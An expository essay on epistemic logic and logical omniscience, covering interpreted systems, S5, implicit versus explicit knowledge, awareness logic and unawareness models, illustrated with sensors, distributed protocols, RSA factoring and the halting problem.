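# Logical omniscience and algorithmic knowledge: what a machine's state determines and what the machine can compute

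## What does it mean to say that a machine's state knows a fact?

Epistemic logic is the logic of knowledge and belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), G. H. von Wright began its modern formal study in 1951, and most later work builds on the interpretation of "knows" in Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). An agent's information usually leaves open several ways the world might be, which logicians call possible worlds. On this interpretation, the agent knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible world that its information leaves open.

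In the 1980s computer scientists began to apply this idea to machines. An engineer might usefully say that a server "doesn't know yet" that a file has arrived, even though servers don't have opinions. Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories of Knowledge in AI and Robotics*, contrasted two accounts of what this could mean. On one account, a machine knows a fact if its state contains a sentence expressing the fact, or sentences from which a logical system can derive it. On the other, which he called the situated-automata approach, knowledge depends on how the machine's state correlates with the state of its surroundings, not on stored sentences. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, stated the situated-automata idea this way: a component knows a fact if the fact is true in every overall state of the system in which the component has its current state.

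That definition is now standard. The same question arises for neural networks, because a rule that a network must not assert what it knows to be false needs some account of what "knows" means.

### Local states, runs and points

Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995) built the general framework in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, where an agent can be a person, a program, a robot or something as simple as a wire. At each moment every agent is in a local state, which is all the information the agent has, as the modeller describes it. A poker player's local state might include the cards in hand, the bets so far and a suspicion that one opponent likes to bluff. The environment's state contains everything else that matters, such as messages still in transit. A global state describes the whole system at one moment by listing the environment's state and each agent's local state.

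Systems change, so the framework adds time, counted 0, 1, 2 and so on by an external clock that the agents may not be able to read. A run is one complete possible history, which assigns a global state to every time. Formally, a system is a set of runs. A point is a run *r* together with a time *m*, written (*r*, *m*), and points serve as possible worlds. An interpreted system is a system plus a rule saying which basic facts ("the buffer is full", "the bit is 0") hold at each point.

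Two points are indistinguishable to an agent if the agent has the same local state at both. The definition of knowledge, with *K* for "the agent knows that", follows directly:

*Kφ* is true at (*r*, *m*) exactly when *φ* is true at every point of the system where the agent has the same local state as at (*r*, *m*).

An agent therefore does not know *φ* when *φ* is false at at least one point that the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. The definition has changed little since. *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange* (2025) and *Optimality of Simultaneous Consensus with Limited Information Exchange* (2025) use it unchanged to study how networked computers reach agreement when some of them fail.

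### A sensor in a cold store

Suppose a cold store has a sensor whose local state is only its reading, "cold" or "warm". A working sensor reads "cold" when the room is below freezing and "warm" when it is above. A jammed sensor reads "warm" at any temperature. We consider only a single moment, so each of the four possible runs contributes one point.

| Point | Room | Sensor | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
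| A | below freezing | working | cold |
| B | below freezing | jammed | warm |
| C | above freezing | working | warm |
| D | above freezing | jammed | warm |

A is the only point where the reading is "cold", so the sensor knows a fact there if that fact is true at A. It therefore knows that the room is below freezing and that the sensor itself is working.

The other three points, B, C and D, share the reading "warm", so at each of them the sensor knows exactly the facts that are true at all three. It does not know that the room is above freezing, which is false at B, or that the room is below freezing, which is false at C and D. By the same check, it does not know whether it is jammed. It does know a weaker fact, that either the room is above freezing or the sensor is jammed, because this is true at all three points.

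Suppose an engineer establishes that only condensation can jam the sensor, and that condensation forms only above freezing. The run containing B is then impossible, so the engineer removes it from the model. The reading "warm" now occurs only at C and D, and the room is above freezing at both, so a sensor that reads "warm" knows that the room is above freezing. The sensor gains this knowledge without any change to its circuitry or reading, because the set of possible histories is smaller. Adding a run can take knowledge away. If a short circuit could produce the reading "cold" in a warm room, the sensor at A would no longer know that the room is below freezing.

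A claim that a machine knows a fact is therefore only as reliable as the set of runs it is based on. If the engineer is wrong about condensation, the sensor never knew that the room was above freezing. Fagin and colleagues leave the choice of runs to the system's designer or analyst, and they call representing a system well more of an art than a science.

The same effect matters in runtime verification, where a monitor watches a running system and raises an alarm when something goes wrong. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a system that emits the signal *p* at every step and may at some step suffer an error that the observer cannot see. In one version, the system emits one more *p* after an error and then emits *r* forever. An observer who sees *r* knows that an error has occurred, because every history that fits the observations contains one. In another version, the system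 keeps emitting *p* after the error, so every faulty history looks exactly like a faultless one and the observer never knows that an error has occurred.

What an observer knows also depends on what the modeller puts into its local state. In a third version, the observer sees a blank at the step with the error and *p* at every later step. Bollig assumes that the observer remembers everything it has seen, so it knows about the error from the blank onward. If its local state held only the latest signal, it would know about the error for one step and then lose that knowledge.

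### The S5 axioms

Having the same local state is a form of sameness, and it behaves as sameness does. Every point has the same local state as itself (the relation is reflexive). If the local state at one point matches that at another, the match holds in the other direction too (symmetric). If the first point matches a second and the second matches a third, the first matches the third (transitive). A relation with these properties is an equivalence relation, and it sorts the points into groups that do not overlap. In the original cold store the groups are {A} and {B, C, D}. An agent knows a fact at a point exactly when the fact holds throughout that point's group, and the laws of *K* follow from this picture:

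- What an agent knows is true. The actual point belongs to its own group, so a fact that holds throughout the group holds there.
- If an agent knows a fact, it knows that it knows it. The fact holds throughout the group, so "the agent knows it" is true at every point in the group as well.
- If an agent does not know a fact, it knows that it does not. The point at which the fact fails is a counterexample for every member of the group. At C, for example, the sensor does not know that the room is above freezing. Because of B it does not know this at B or D either, and so it knows that it does not know.
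- If an agent knows one fact, and knows that this fact implies another, it knows the other.
- If a fact holds at every point of the system, the agent knows it at every point.

Together with ordinary propositional logic, these principles make up the system that logicians call S5. The last is a rule of inference, and the others are axioms. Philosophers still dispute whether the two about knowing what one knows and does not know are true of people, but in interpreted systems both follow directly from the definition of knowledge. The last two principles on the list hold in any model that defines knowledge as truth across a set of possible worlds, even without an equivalence relation. They also lead to logical omniscience, which means that an agent knows all logical truths and all consequences of what it knows.

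Particular systems can obey laws of knowledge beyond those of S5. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed that some states of knowledge that S5 permits cannot arise when agents never forget, start from observations of an unchanging world, and communicate in ways that this world cannot affect. An analyst therefore has to examine how a system works to decide which laws hold.

### Knowledge that the designer ascribes

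Under this definition, the sensor "knows" that the room is above freezing or the sensor is jammed. It does so without performing any inference, and it has no internal representation of freezing or of jamming. A person with the table of points in view works the fact out and attributes the knowledge to the sensor. Sergot (2008), in *'Interpreted Systems' and Epistemic Logic*, calls this a bird's-eye notion of knowledge, in which the agent's local state contains enough information to settle the fact, whether or not the agent has done the reasoning. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi write that a process cannot answer questions on the basis of its knowledge in this sense. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The Synthesis of Digital Machines with Provable Epistemic Properties*, observed that a machine can satisfy all of S5 through the correlation between its state and the state of its environment, with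 no formulas in memory.

In an interpreted system, the possible worlds are points in the system's runs, and two points are related for an agent when its local state is the same at both. Two people who agree on the runs and the local states must therefore agree on what each agent knows. This addresses a complaint by critics of modal logic in computer science, that its possible worlds and the relation between them corresponded to nothing definite in a computer. Wooldridge (2000), in *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency*, calls a theory of agents computationally grounded when a concrete computational model can interpret it in this way.

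The notion is also useful in design, as a standard example shows. A sender must send a receiver one bit over a line that sometimes loses messages but never alters them. The sender repeats the bit until it receives an acknowledgement. The receiver waits for the bit and then sends acknowledgements forever. Sergot reduces this to six global states, three for each value of the bit: the receiver does not have the bit yet, the receiver has the bit but the sender has no acknowledgement, or the sender has an acknowledgement.

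When the bit is 0 and the receiver has it, the receiver's local state fits two of the six global states. The bit is 0 in both, so the receiver knows the bit. Until an acknowledgement arrives, the sender's local state is the same whether or not the bit got through, so the sender does not know that the receiver knows the bit. Once the acknowledgement arrives, the sender's local state fits only one global state, and the sender knows that the receiver knows. The receiver never knows that its acknowledgement arrived, because its local state is the same either way. Fagin and colleagues conclude that the sender should not stop until it knows that the receiver knows the bit, because otherwise the bit may never arrive. This analysis leaves out what either machine can compute.

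### Implicit and explicit knowledge

Many uses of "know" involve computing, so researchers distinguish implicit knowledge from explicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge, which *K* describes, is everything that the agent's local state determines, given the runs of the system. Explicit knowledge is what the agent can recognise, state or act on. A computer that has just loaded a list of ten thousand numbers implicitly knows their sum, because the sum is the same at every point where the computer holds that list. It knows the sum explicitly only when it can produce it, which requires adding the numbers. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, argue that an agent can base its actions only on what it knows explicitly, and they define explicit knowledge through an algorithm that forms part of the agent's local state. Other definitions differ on what the agent must be able to do. Some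 analyses need both notions. For example, Halpern and Pucella (2012), in *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, use implicit knowledge for what can happen when a security protocol runs, and explicit knowledge for the limits on what an attacker can calculate.

A sum takes little computation, but many other facts that a local state determines take a lot, and complexity theory has terms for the difference. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of instructions it executes is at most a constant multiple of a fixed power of its input's length, such as the square or the cube. Theorists use this as a rough test of whether a computation stays practical as inputs grow. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. A standard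 example is deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for this or any other NP-hard problem.

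## Why does the model credit agents with facts they could never compute?

The definition of *K* includes nothing about time, memory or methods of working things out. Whether an agent knows a fact therefore does not depend on how hard the fact is to derive, and the agent is logically omniscient as a result.

### The forms of logical omniscience

A sentence is valid if it is true at every point of every system, as "the room is cold or it is not cold" is. Logical omniscience consists of three laws. The first two are familiar from S5, and the truth condition for *K* is enough to derive all three:

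- An agent knows every valid sentence. A valid sentence is true at every point, so it is true at every point where the agent has its current local state.
- Knowledge is closed under known implication: an agent that knows *φ*, and knows that *φ* implies *ψ*, also knows *ψ*. At every point where the agent has its current local state, both *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*" are true, so *ψ* is true there too.
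- Knowledge is closed under logical equivalence: if *φ* and *ψ* are logically equivalent, an agent that knows one knows the other. Equivalent sentences are true at exactly the same points, so if one holds wherever the agent has its current local state, the other does as well.

Together these laws imply that an agent who knows the premises of a proof also knows its conclusion, however long the proof is. One result is that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, knows all of its theorems. Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, calls this result absurd.

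An agent also cannot know or believe a contradiction, as long as it considers at least one world possible. People, however, can hold inconsistent beliefs. Parikh cites a puzzle from Daniel Kahneman's Nobel lecture, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people are first inclined to answer 10. At Princeton, 47 of 93 students answered wrongly, as did 164 of 293 at Michigan. A student who accepts the premises and answers "10 cents" holds beliefs that cannot all be true in the same possible world.

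Closure under equivalence causes problems even when no hard calculation is involved. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III, who ruled England around 1700. Suppose William knew that England could avoid a war with France. This is logically equivalent to "England could avoid a war with France, and either it could avoid a nuclear war with France or it could not." In the standard model William therefore knew the longer sentence too, although he had no concept of nuclear war. Kubyshkina and Petrolo point out that three existing logics of ignorance have the same defect, because in each of them an agent who is ignorant of one sentence is ignorant of every equivalent one.

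Changing which points count as indistinguishable for the agent does not remove these laws, because their derivations depend only on the word "every" in the truth condition and so work for any relation between points. If the analyst relates every point to every other, the agent knows as little as possible, only the facts that hold everywhere, but these still include all the valid sentences. If the analyst relates no point to any point, even itself, the agent knows every sentence, contradictions included, because there is no related point at which a sentence could fail. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, start from models in which the actual world need not be among those the agent considers possible. The agent can then be wrong, so such models suit belief better than knowledge, but the agent still accepts every valid sentence and every consequence of what it accepts.

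### Facts that the local state settles

Interpreted systems add a stronger form of omniscience, which concerns facts about the agent's own data. Suppose that the truth of *φ* is a function of the agent's local state. In other words, there is a function *f* such that *φ* is true at a point exactly when *f*(*s*) = true, where *s* is the agent's local state at that point. Then at every point the agent either knows *φ* or knows that *φ* is false. The proof takes two lines:

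1. If *f*(*s*) = true, then *φ* is true at every point where the agent's local state is *s*, so the agent knows *φ*.
2. If *f*(*s*) = false, then *φ* is false at every such point, so the agent knows that *φ* is false.

Conversely, if an agent knows at every point whether *φ* is true, then *φ* has the same truth value at all points where the agent has the same local state, so its truth is a function of the local state.

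The proof requires only that *f* exist. A mathematical function is any rule that pairs each input with one output, and there may be no fast way to compute it, or no way at all.

### From 8051 to the halting problem

Suppose a machine's local state is a single whole number held in memory, and the number is 8051. Since 8051 = 83 × 97, the sentence "83 divides the stored number" is true at every point where the machine holds 8051, so the machine knows it. A machine that looked for the factors could divide by the primes in order and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83. *K* holds equally for a machine that has done this work and for one that has no circuit for division. The sentence "8051 = 83 × 97" does not mention the stored number and is true at every point of any system that interprets arithmetic normally, so even the sensor in the cold store knows it.

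Now suppose the stored number is a 2048-bit product of two secret primes, which has 617 decimal digits. RSA, a widely used encryption method, relies on the difficulty of recovering such primes from their product. The product determines its prime factors just as 8051 does, so in the model the machine knows them.

Nobody has publicly shown how to find them in practice. According to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, RSA-2048 (a public challenge number of this size) remained unfactored on 1 December 2026. The record was the 896-bit RSA-896. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that a researcher at the AI company Anthropic factored it in September 2026 with the company's model Claude and idle graphics processors (GPUs). The computation took about 30 GPU-years. *Is RSA broken?* extrapolates from the best published method to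 estimate that RSA-2048 would take about 35 billion times as much work.

The Straits Times' *German cybersecurity agency examines claim RSA-2048 encryption was cracked* (2026) reported on 30 November that the agency was reviewing the claim and that no AI laboratory had confirmed it. Three days later, Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Someone could still find a faster factoring method, since nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. But this would make no difference to *K*, because any computer that held RSA-896 in memory before September 2026 already knew its factors in the sense *K* defines.

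Given enough time, a machine can factor any number, but for some kinds of fact no algorithm works in every case. Suppose a machine stores a program and an input for it. The stored text determines whether the program would eventually halt on that input or run forever, so in the model, the machine knows which. Yet Alan Turing's work of the 1930s implies that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input. If such an algorithm *H* existed, an engineer could use it to build a program *D* that takes the text of any program, uses *H* to determine whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. *D* runs forever if *H* outputs "halts", and halts if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *D* is given its own text, *H*'s output about *D* is therefore wrong either way, so no such algorithm exists. A machine can confirm that a program halts by running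 it until it stops, but running a program for any finite time without its stopping doesn't prove that it will run forever.

This result concerns all programs at once. For any single program, a trivial algorithm gives the right answer, either the one that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs forever". Parikh argues that complexity and undecidability apply to infinite families of questions, so they cannot explain why someone doesn't know the answer to one particular question. His example is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, which nobody had settled when he wrote. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and proves it in one line. This is a good objection to explaining a mathematician's ignorance of one conjecture by computational complexity. It is weaker for machines that must handle any input,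 because their designers need one method that works for the whole family of questions.

### When acting on knowledge is infeasible

Ordinary engineering problems can also require knowledge that takes too much computation to obtain. *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) studies networks of processors that exchange messages in rounds, where some processors may be faulty and the working ones must act at the same moment. In one such task, the distributed firing squad, an outside source may send a "start" signal to some of the processors at unpredictable times. If a working processor receives one, all the working processors must later "fire" in the same round. If no processor receives a signal, no working processor may fire.

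To fire together, the working processors need common knowledge that a signal has arrived, which means that all of them know it, all of them know that all of them know it, and so on without end. Moses and Tuttle proved that this is also sufficient. If the processors pass on in every round everything they have seen, and fire as soon as they have this common knowledge, their protocol is optimal in all runs, meaning that for every pattern of inputs and faults they fire as early as they could under any other protocol.

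The remaining problem is to compute when common knowledge has arisen. Its difficulty depends on the failure model, which specifies what a faulty processor may do. In the table, P = NP is the unproven hypothesis that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm.

| Failure model | What goes wrong at a faulty processor | Is there an optimal protocol that runs in polynomial time? |
|---|---|---|
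| Omissions | It fails to send some messages | Yes |
| Receiving omissions | It fails to receive some messages | Yes |
| Generalized omissions | It may fail to send and to receive | Only if P = NP |
| Generalized omissions with information | The same, but the intended receiver of a lost message can tell which side was at fault | Yes |

In the generalized omissions model, a lost message shows only that its sender or its intended receiver is faulty. If messages are missing between A and B, A and C, and A and D, a fault in A alone could explain all the losses. If they are missing between A and B and between C and D, at least two processors are faulty. Finding the smallest set of faulty processors that could explain all the losses is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

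The size of that set matters because the designer assumes a maximum number of faults. If a group of processors can show that this many faulty processors lie outside the group, then all its members must be working, and everything they have seen becomes common knowledge one round later. Moses and Tuttle used this connection to prove that testing for the relevant common knowledge is NP-hard, even in networks where most processors are sure to be working.

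For almost any natural task of this kind, the existence of a polynomial-time protocol that is optimal in all runs would imply P = NP, however its designer wrote it, so the difficulty doesn't come from writing the protocol in terms of knowledge. The proof of this result assumes that the permitted number of faults grows with the network, so it doesn't cover large networks with only a few possible faults.

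Each working processor has the knowledge it needs, in the sense of *K*, at the earliest moment when any protocol could fire. But unless P = NP, no practical program can always recognise that moment. Moses and Tuttle concluded that the field needed a theory of resource-bounded knowledge that would match what processors with limited computing power can do.

### What *K* measures well

The best defence of *K* is that it measures an agent's information, which is what matters for some purposes. If an agent does not know whether *φ* is true, there are two points where the agent has the same local state, with *φ* true at one and false at the other. Any deterministic algorithm that uses only the local state gives the same answer at both points, so it cannot be right at both. A proof that an agent lacks knowledge in the sense of *K* therefore applies to every such algorithm, regardless of its speed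 or memory.

This makes *K* well suited to impossibility results. In the earlier example of a sender and a receiver on an unreliable line, no program on the sender can determine, before an acknowledgement arrives, whether the bit got through. Moses and Tuttle's work also shows that no protocol can make the processors fire before they have common knowledge, whether or not P = NP.

*K* is also suited to describing secrecy against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose two people share a random secret bit, the key. To send a one-bit message, the sender transmits it unchanged if the key is 0 and flips it if the key is 1. An eavesdropper who sees a 1 cannot tell whether the message was 1 with key 0 or 0 with key 1, and so does not know the message, regardless of how much they can compute.

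Most encryption in use gives a weaker guarantee. An eavesdropper on an RSA message has the encrypted text and the public key, which together determine the message, so the eavesdropper already knows it in the sense of *K*. If secrecy were defined by *K*, every such system would count as insecure. Halpern and Pucella therefore list attackers who cannot factor large numbers among the cases that call for a different notion of knowledge. An agent who does not know a fact in the sense of *K* cannot reliably work it out by any means, but one who does may still be unable to compute it.

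### What the idealisation leaves out

A common reply to these difficulties is that omniscience is an idealisation, like a physicist's frictionless plane. In *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991), Stalnaker asked what exactly the theory idealises. A physicist can ignore friction where its effects are small and add it back where they are not, but the effects of computational limits are rarely small. As Stalnaker observed, a logically omniscient agent has no use for deductive reasoning, so the assumption distorts every situation in which agents reason.

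Omniscience is hard to accept as an ideal of rationality that real agents ought to approach, because an agent that tried to draw every consequence of its beliefs would never finish. It also seems odd to call someone irrational for not knowing the factors of a 617-digit number. *K* is easier to defend as a description of implicit knowledge, but then *K* alone does not predict what the agent will say or do.

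The philosopher Schwarz raises a similar problem for standard Bayesianism, which represents beliefs as probabilities and assumes that all of an agent's information is instantly accessible. He would prefer a model that drops this assumption without specifying how the agent's mind works, such as whether it stores information as sentences, but he thinks it is not obvious that anyone can build one.

Parikh asks what anyone learns from deduction if the conclusion was already implicit in the premises. He begins with Plato's *Meno*, in which Socrates asks a slave boy how to double the area of a square whose side is 2, so that the new area is 8. The boy first suggests a side of 4, which gives an area of 16, and then a side of 3, which gives 9. Socrates leads him to use the diagonal of the original square as the new side, and concludes that the boy had the answer in him all along. Parikh sees a tension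 in this, because if the boy already had the answer, deduction was unnecessary, yet Socrates needed a chain of deductions to bring it out. The possible-worlds model also leads to Socrates' conclusion. The theorem about the diagonal is true in every possible world, so learning it rules out none of them, and by the standard definition the boy knew it before the conversation began.

Parikh doubts that technical repairs are enough. He argues that awareness, impossible worlds and appeals to computational complexity all adjust a logic that assumes omniscience, when the first task is to say how one could tell what someone knows or believes. He judges this by people's choices, including which bets they accept and whether they answer "yes", "no" or "not sure" to a question. He calls a state of belief incomplete if the person accepts some sentences but not everything that follows from them, and incoherent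 if the person denies something that follows. On this account, the boy's beliefs are both incomplete and incoherent at the start, and the deduction changes which sentences he accepts.

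## Can a limit on what an agent is aware of close the gap?

Someone who has never heard of a concept knows nothing about it in the everyday sense. Fagin and Halpern built a logic on this observation in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985; full version 1988). Fagin and colleagues give the example of asking someone who doesn't follow computer jargon whether the price of SIMMs, the memory modules of the early 1990s, is going down. The person would probably be puzzled rather than answer "yes", "no" or "I'm not sure".

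The logic leaves *K* as it was and adds a filter. At each point the modeller gives the agent an awareness set, which contains the sentences the agent is able to consider there. With *A* for "the agent is aware of" and *E* for "the agent explicitly knows", the definitions are:

*Aφ* is true at a point exactly when *φ* is in the agent's awareness set at that point.

*Eφ* is true at a point exactly when *Aφ* and *Kφ* are both true there.

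An agent can be aware of a sentence without accepting it. Its awareness set can contain both a sentence and its negation, or a sentence whose truth the agent cannot determine.

Suppose the computer in a vaccine cold store has a reliable log entry showing that the room was above freezing overnight. In every run of the system, a night above freezing ruins the vaccine. Let *p* be "the room was above freezing overnight", *q* "the vaccine is useless" and *r* "someone left the door open". The log does not show whether *r* is true. The modeller puts only *p*, "*p* implies *q*" and *r* into the computer's awareness set.

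| Sentence | In the awareness set? | Implicitly known? | Explicitly known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | yes | yes | yes |
| *p* implies *q* | yes | yes | yes |
| *q* | no | yes | no |
| *r* | yes | no | no |

The computer explicitly knows *p* and "*p* implies *q*" but not *q*, so explicit knowledge is not closed under known implication. It also does not explicitly know "*p* or not *p*", which is valid but outside its awareness set. Closure under equivalence fails in the same way, so William III could explicitly know that England could avoid a war with France without explicitly knowing the equivalent sentence about nuclear war.

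The agent is still logically omniscient within the limits of its awareness. It explicitly knows every valid sentence that it is aware of. If it explicitly knows *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*", and is aware of *ψ*, then it explicitly knows *ψ*. Both laws hold because *K* includes every valid sentence and is closed under implication, so explicit knowledge requires only awareness in addition.

This logic also cannot represent inconsistent beliefs, as Reichgelt points out in the survey *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*. Every explicit belief is also an implicit one, so the logic cannot describe the students who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong. Fagin and Halpern proposed a separate logic for such cases, in which an agent resembles a society of minds whose members can contradict one another.

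### Conditions on awareness sets

Fagin and Halpern did not tie "aware" to one meaning. It could mean that the agent is familiar with everything a sentence mentions, that it can work out whether the sentence is true, or that it can do so within a given time. Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, describe a traditional division between "awareness of", which concerns the basic propositions an agent can refer to, and "awareness that", which concerns complex sentences and can include the ability to compute their truth in time. Modellers usually choose from four conditions, depending on the meaning they have in mind:

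- Closure under subformulas: if the awareness set contains a sentence, it contains every sentence that forms part of it. This suits a program that evaluates a sentence only after evaluating its parts.
- Generation by basic propositions: the modeller picks some basic propositions, and the awareness set consists of all the sentences that use no others. The agent's awareness then amounts to a vocabulary.
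- Awareness of one's own awareness: if the agent is aware of *φ*, it is aware of "I am aware of *φ*".
- Knowledge of one's own awareness: the agent has the same awareness set at all points it cannot distinguish. This holds automatically if the awareness set depends only on the local state.

The last condition matters for introspection. Suppose an agent explicitly knows *φ*. To explicitly know that it does, it must be aware of the sentence "I explicitly know *φ*", and that sentence must be true at every point the agent cannot distinguish from the actual one. Since *K* obeys S5, the agent implicitly knows *φ* at all those points. But if *φ* is missing from its awareness set at one of them, it does not explicitly know *φ* there, and so at the actual point it does not explicitly know that it knows *φ*. This cannot happen if the agent has the same awareness set at all these points.

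None of the four conditions is required, and awareness can even depend on word order. An agent may be aware of "*φ* or *ψ*" but not of "*ψ* or *φ*". Hector Levesque, who had proposed an earlier logic of explicit belief, objected to such fine distinctions. Fagin and Halpern considered them realistic, and Reichgelt agrees. A program that works on the left half of a sentence first may quickly find that *φ* is true, but get stuck if *ψ* comes first. Order can matter to people too. Fagin and colleagues give the example of multiplying 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which is easier when the 0 comes first.

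### How closure under implication returns

In the vaccine example, the computer was aware of "*p* implies *q*" but not of *q*. Reichgelt finds this counter-intuitive, because it is hard to see how an agent could consider the whole sentence without being able to consider its second half. But the agent implicitly knows *q* whatever the modeller does, so in this logic only being unaware of *q* can keep it from explicitly knowing *q*.

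If awareness is a matter of vocabulary, no such gap can arise:

1. Suppose an agent explicitly knows *φ* and "*φ* implies *ψ*". It then implicitly knows both sentences and is aware of both.
2. Implicit knowledge is closed under known implication, so the agent implicitly knows *ψ*.
3. Every basic proposition in *ψ* also occurs in "*φ* implies *ψ*". The agent is aware of the longer sentence, so it is aware of *ψ*.
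4. The agent implicitly knows *ψ* and is aware of it, so it explicitly knows *ψ*.

Step 3 would work equally well with closure under subformulas alone. Fagin and colleagues call this assumption "seemingly innocuous" and then show how much follows from it. They also concede that it is wrong for agents with limited resources, because a program can recognise "*φ* or not *φ*" as true from its form without finding out anything about *φ*.

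The return of closure does little harm in the vaccine example, since any working computer could take that one step, but it is a more serious problem in the factoring example. There, a machine stores a 617-digit product of two secret primes, and the question is whether the hundredth binary digit of the smaller prime is a 1. (Whether a particular number divides the product would be a poor test, because one division answers it.) The stored number determines the answer, so the machine implicitly knows it. If the machine's vocabulary includes the basic proposition "the hundredth digit is 1", the machine is aware of that sentence and its negation, and it explicitly knows whichever is true. The same holds for all the other digits of both primes, so a machine that can consider these questions explicitly knows both primes in full.

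The modeller could avoid this result by removing the digits from the machine's vocabulary, but that would misdescribe the difficulty. People who try to break RSA understand what "prime factor" and "hundredth digit" mean, but have no feasible way to compute the factors.

Fagin and Halpern knew that these were separate problems. According to Reichgelt, they distinguished four reasons why agents fall short of omniscience: they may lack a concept, lack computing resources, lack a rule of inference, or fail to put together things they learned in different contexts. They also objected that in Levesque's logic, an agent that is aware of all the basic propositions in a valid sentence of propositional logic must explicitly believe the sentence, even though working out its truth might take a very long time. The objection applies equally to their own logic when an awareness set contains every sentence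 built from a given vocabulary, which is why they allowed an awareness set to be any set of sentences.

### The price of arbitrary awareness sets

A modeller can use that freedom to handle factoring by leaving each sentence about the primes' digits, and its negation, out of the awareness set. The machine then correctly has no explicit knowledge of the digits, but only because the modeller had already judged, on grounds outside the logic, that the machine could not compute them.

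The awareness set for a computer that stored RSA-896 before September 2026 should leave out the digits of the number's factors, and the set for a computer that has since finished the factorisation should include them. Awareness logic can represent both cases, but the modeller has to find out what the computer has done or could do to know which one applies, and the awareness set only records the result.

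The modeller's freedom to choose the awareness set also allows descriptions of agents that fit nothing real. Solaki (2017), in *Steps out of Logical Omniscience*, objects that an agent can fail to know a trivial consequence of its knowledge just because of how the modeller built that set. Reasonable conditions such as closure under subformulas would give the agent some logical competence, but they also bring back closure under implication. Solaki concludes that it is hard to strike a balance using awareness. Halpern and Pucella note that if the modeller may also describe an agent that considers no world possible, awareness sets can make any finite list of sentences exactly what the agent knows.

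One answer to the complaint that the awareness set is arbitrary is to derive it from something else in the model. Lorini and Song (2022) compute it from the agent's belief base, a stored set of sentences, so the modeller no longer chooses it separately, though the choice of belief base still needs justification. Fagin and colleagues recommend looking for natural notions of awareness. One candidate counts an agent as aware of a sentence when the agent's algorithm gives a definite answer about it.

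### Konolige's criticism

Kurt Konolige, who defended a sentential view of belief in *What Awareness Isn't* (1986), made a more technical objection, which Solaki reports. Possible-worlds models are attractive partly because laws of knowledge such as those of S5 correspond to simple properties of the relation between worlds. Awareness breaks this link because it adds conditions that are not properties of that relation. For an agent that explicitly believes *φ* to explicitly believe that it does so, it must also implicitly believe that it is aware of *φ* and be aware of the sentence "I explicitly believe *φ*".

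Konolige's objection has a fair reply in interpreted systems. If the local state fixes the awareness set, the first condition holds for knowledge without any special assumption. If awareness depends only on vocabulary, the second holds as well, because "I explicitly know *φ*" contains no basic proposition that *φ* lacks. But the reply is most natural for vocabularies, and there explicit knowledge is again closed under implication. A modeller who uses arbitrary awareness sets to represent limits on computation has to add the second condition as a separate assumption, so the objection still applies.

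In Konolige's own alternative, an agent has a set of basic sentences and a set of inference rules, which need not be complete, and it believes whatever it can derive from them. Reichgelt tentatively prefers approaches of this kind, though Konolige's agent still believes everything its rules can eventually reach, however much effort that takes. Fagin and colleagues defend awareness logic's combination of possible worlds with a list of sentences. Because they use the list only for what the agent is aware of, they can still treat knowledge as truth in all the worlds the agent considers possible. This preserves conditional laws that would not hold if knowledge were just a list of sentences. The approach is useful for studying how an agent's information and attention interact, but it does not help determine what a given machine can compute.

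### Unawareness in economics

Economists adopted awareness to model agents who lack a concept, the problem it suits best. An investor who is uncertain whether a factory roof contains asbestos can pay for an inspection, but one who has never thought of asbestos will not consider doing so. Standard economic models make it hard to distinguish these two investors.

These models use a state space, a set of possible states of the world, and replace each sentence by an event, the set of states in which the sentence is true. Modica and Rustichini (1994) and then Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, argued that this framework leaves no room for genuine unawareness. The result of 1998 rests on four assumptions:

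- Plausibility: an agent that is unaware of an event does not know the event, and does not know that it does not know it.
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that it is unaware of a particular event.
- AU introspection: an agent that is unaware of an event is also unaware that it is unaware of it.
- Necessitation: an agent knows the event that contains every state.

Suppose an agent is unaware of an event, such as the presence of asbestos, and let *U* be the event that it is unaware of it. The contradiction takes four steps:

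1. By AU introspection, the agent is unaware of *U*.
2. By plausibility, applied to *U*, the agent does not know that it does not know *U*.
3. By KU introspection, the agent does not know *U* in any state, so "the agent does not know *U*" is the event that contains every state.
4. By necessitation, the agent knows that event. It therefore does know that it does not know *U*, which contradicts step 2.

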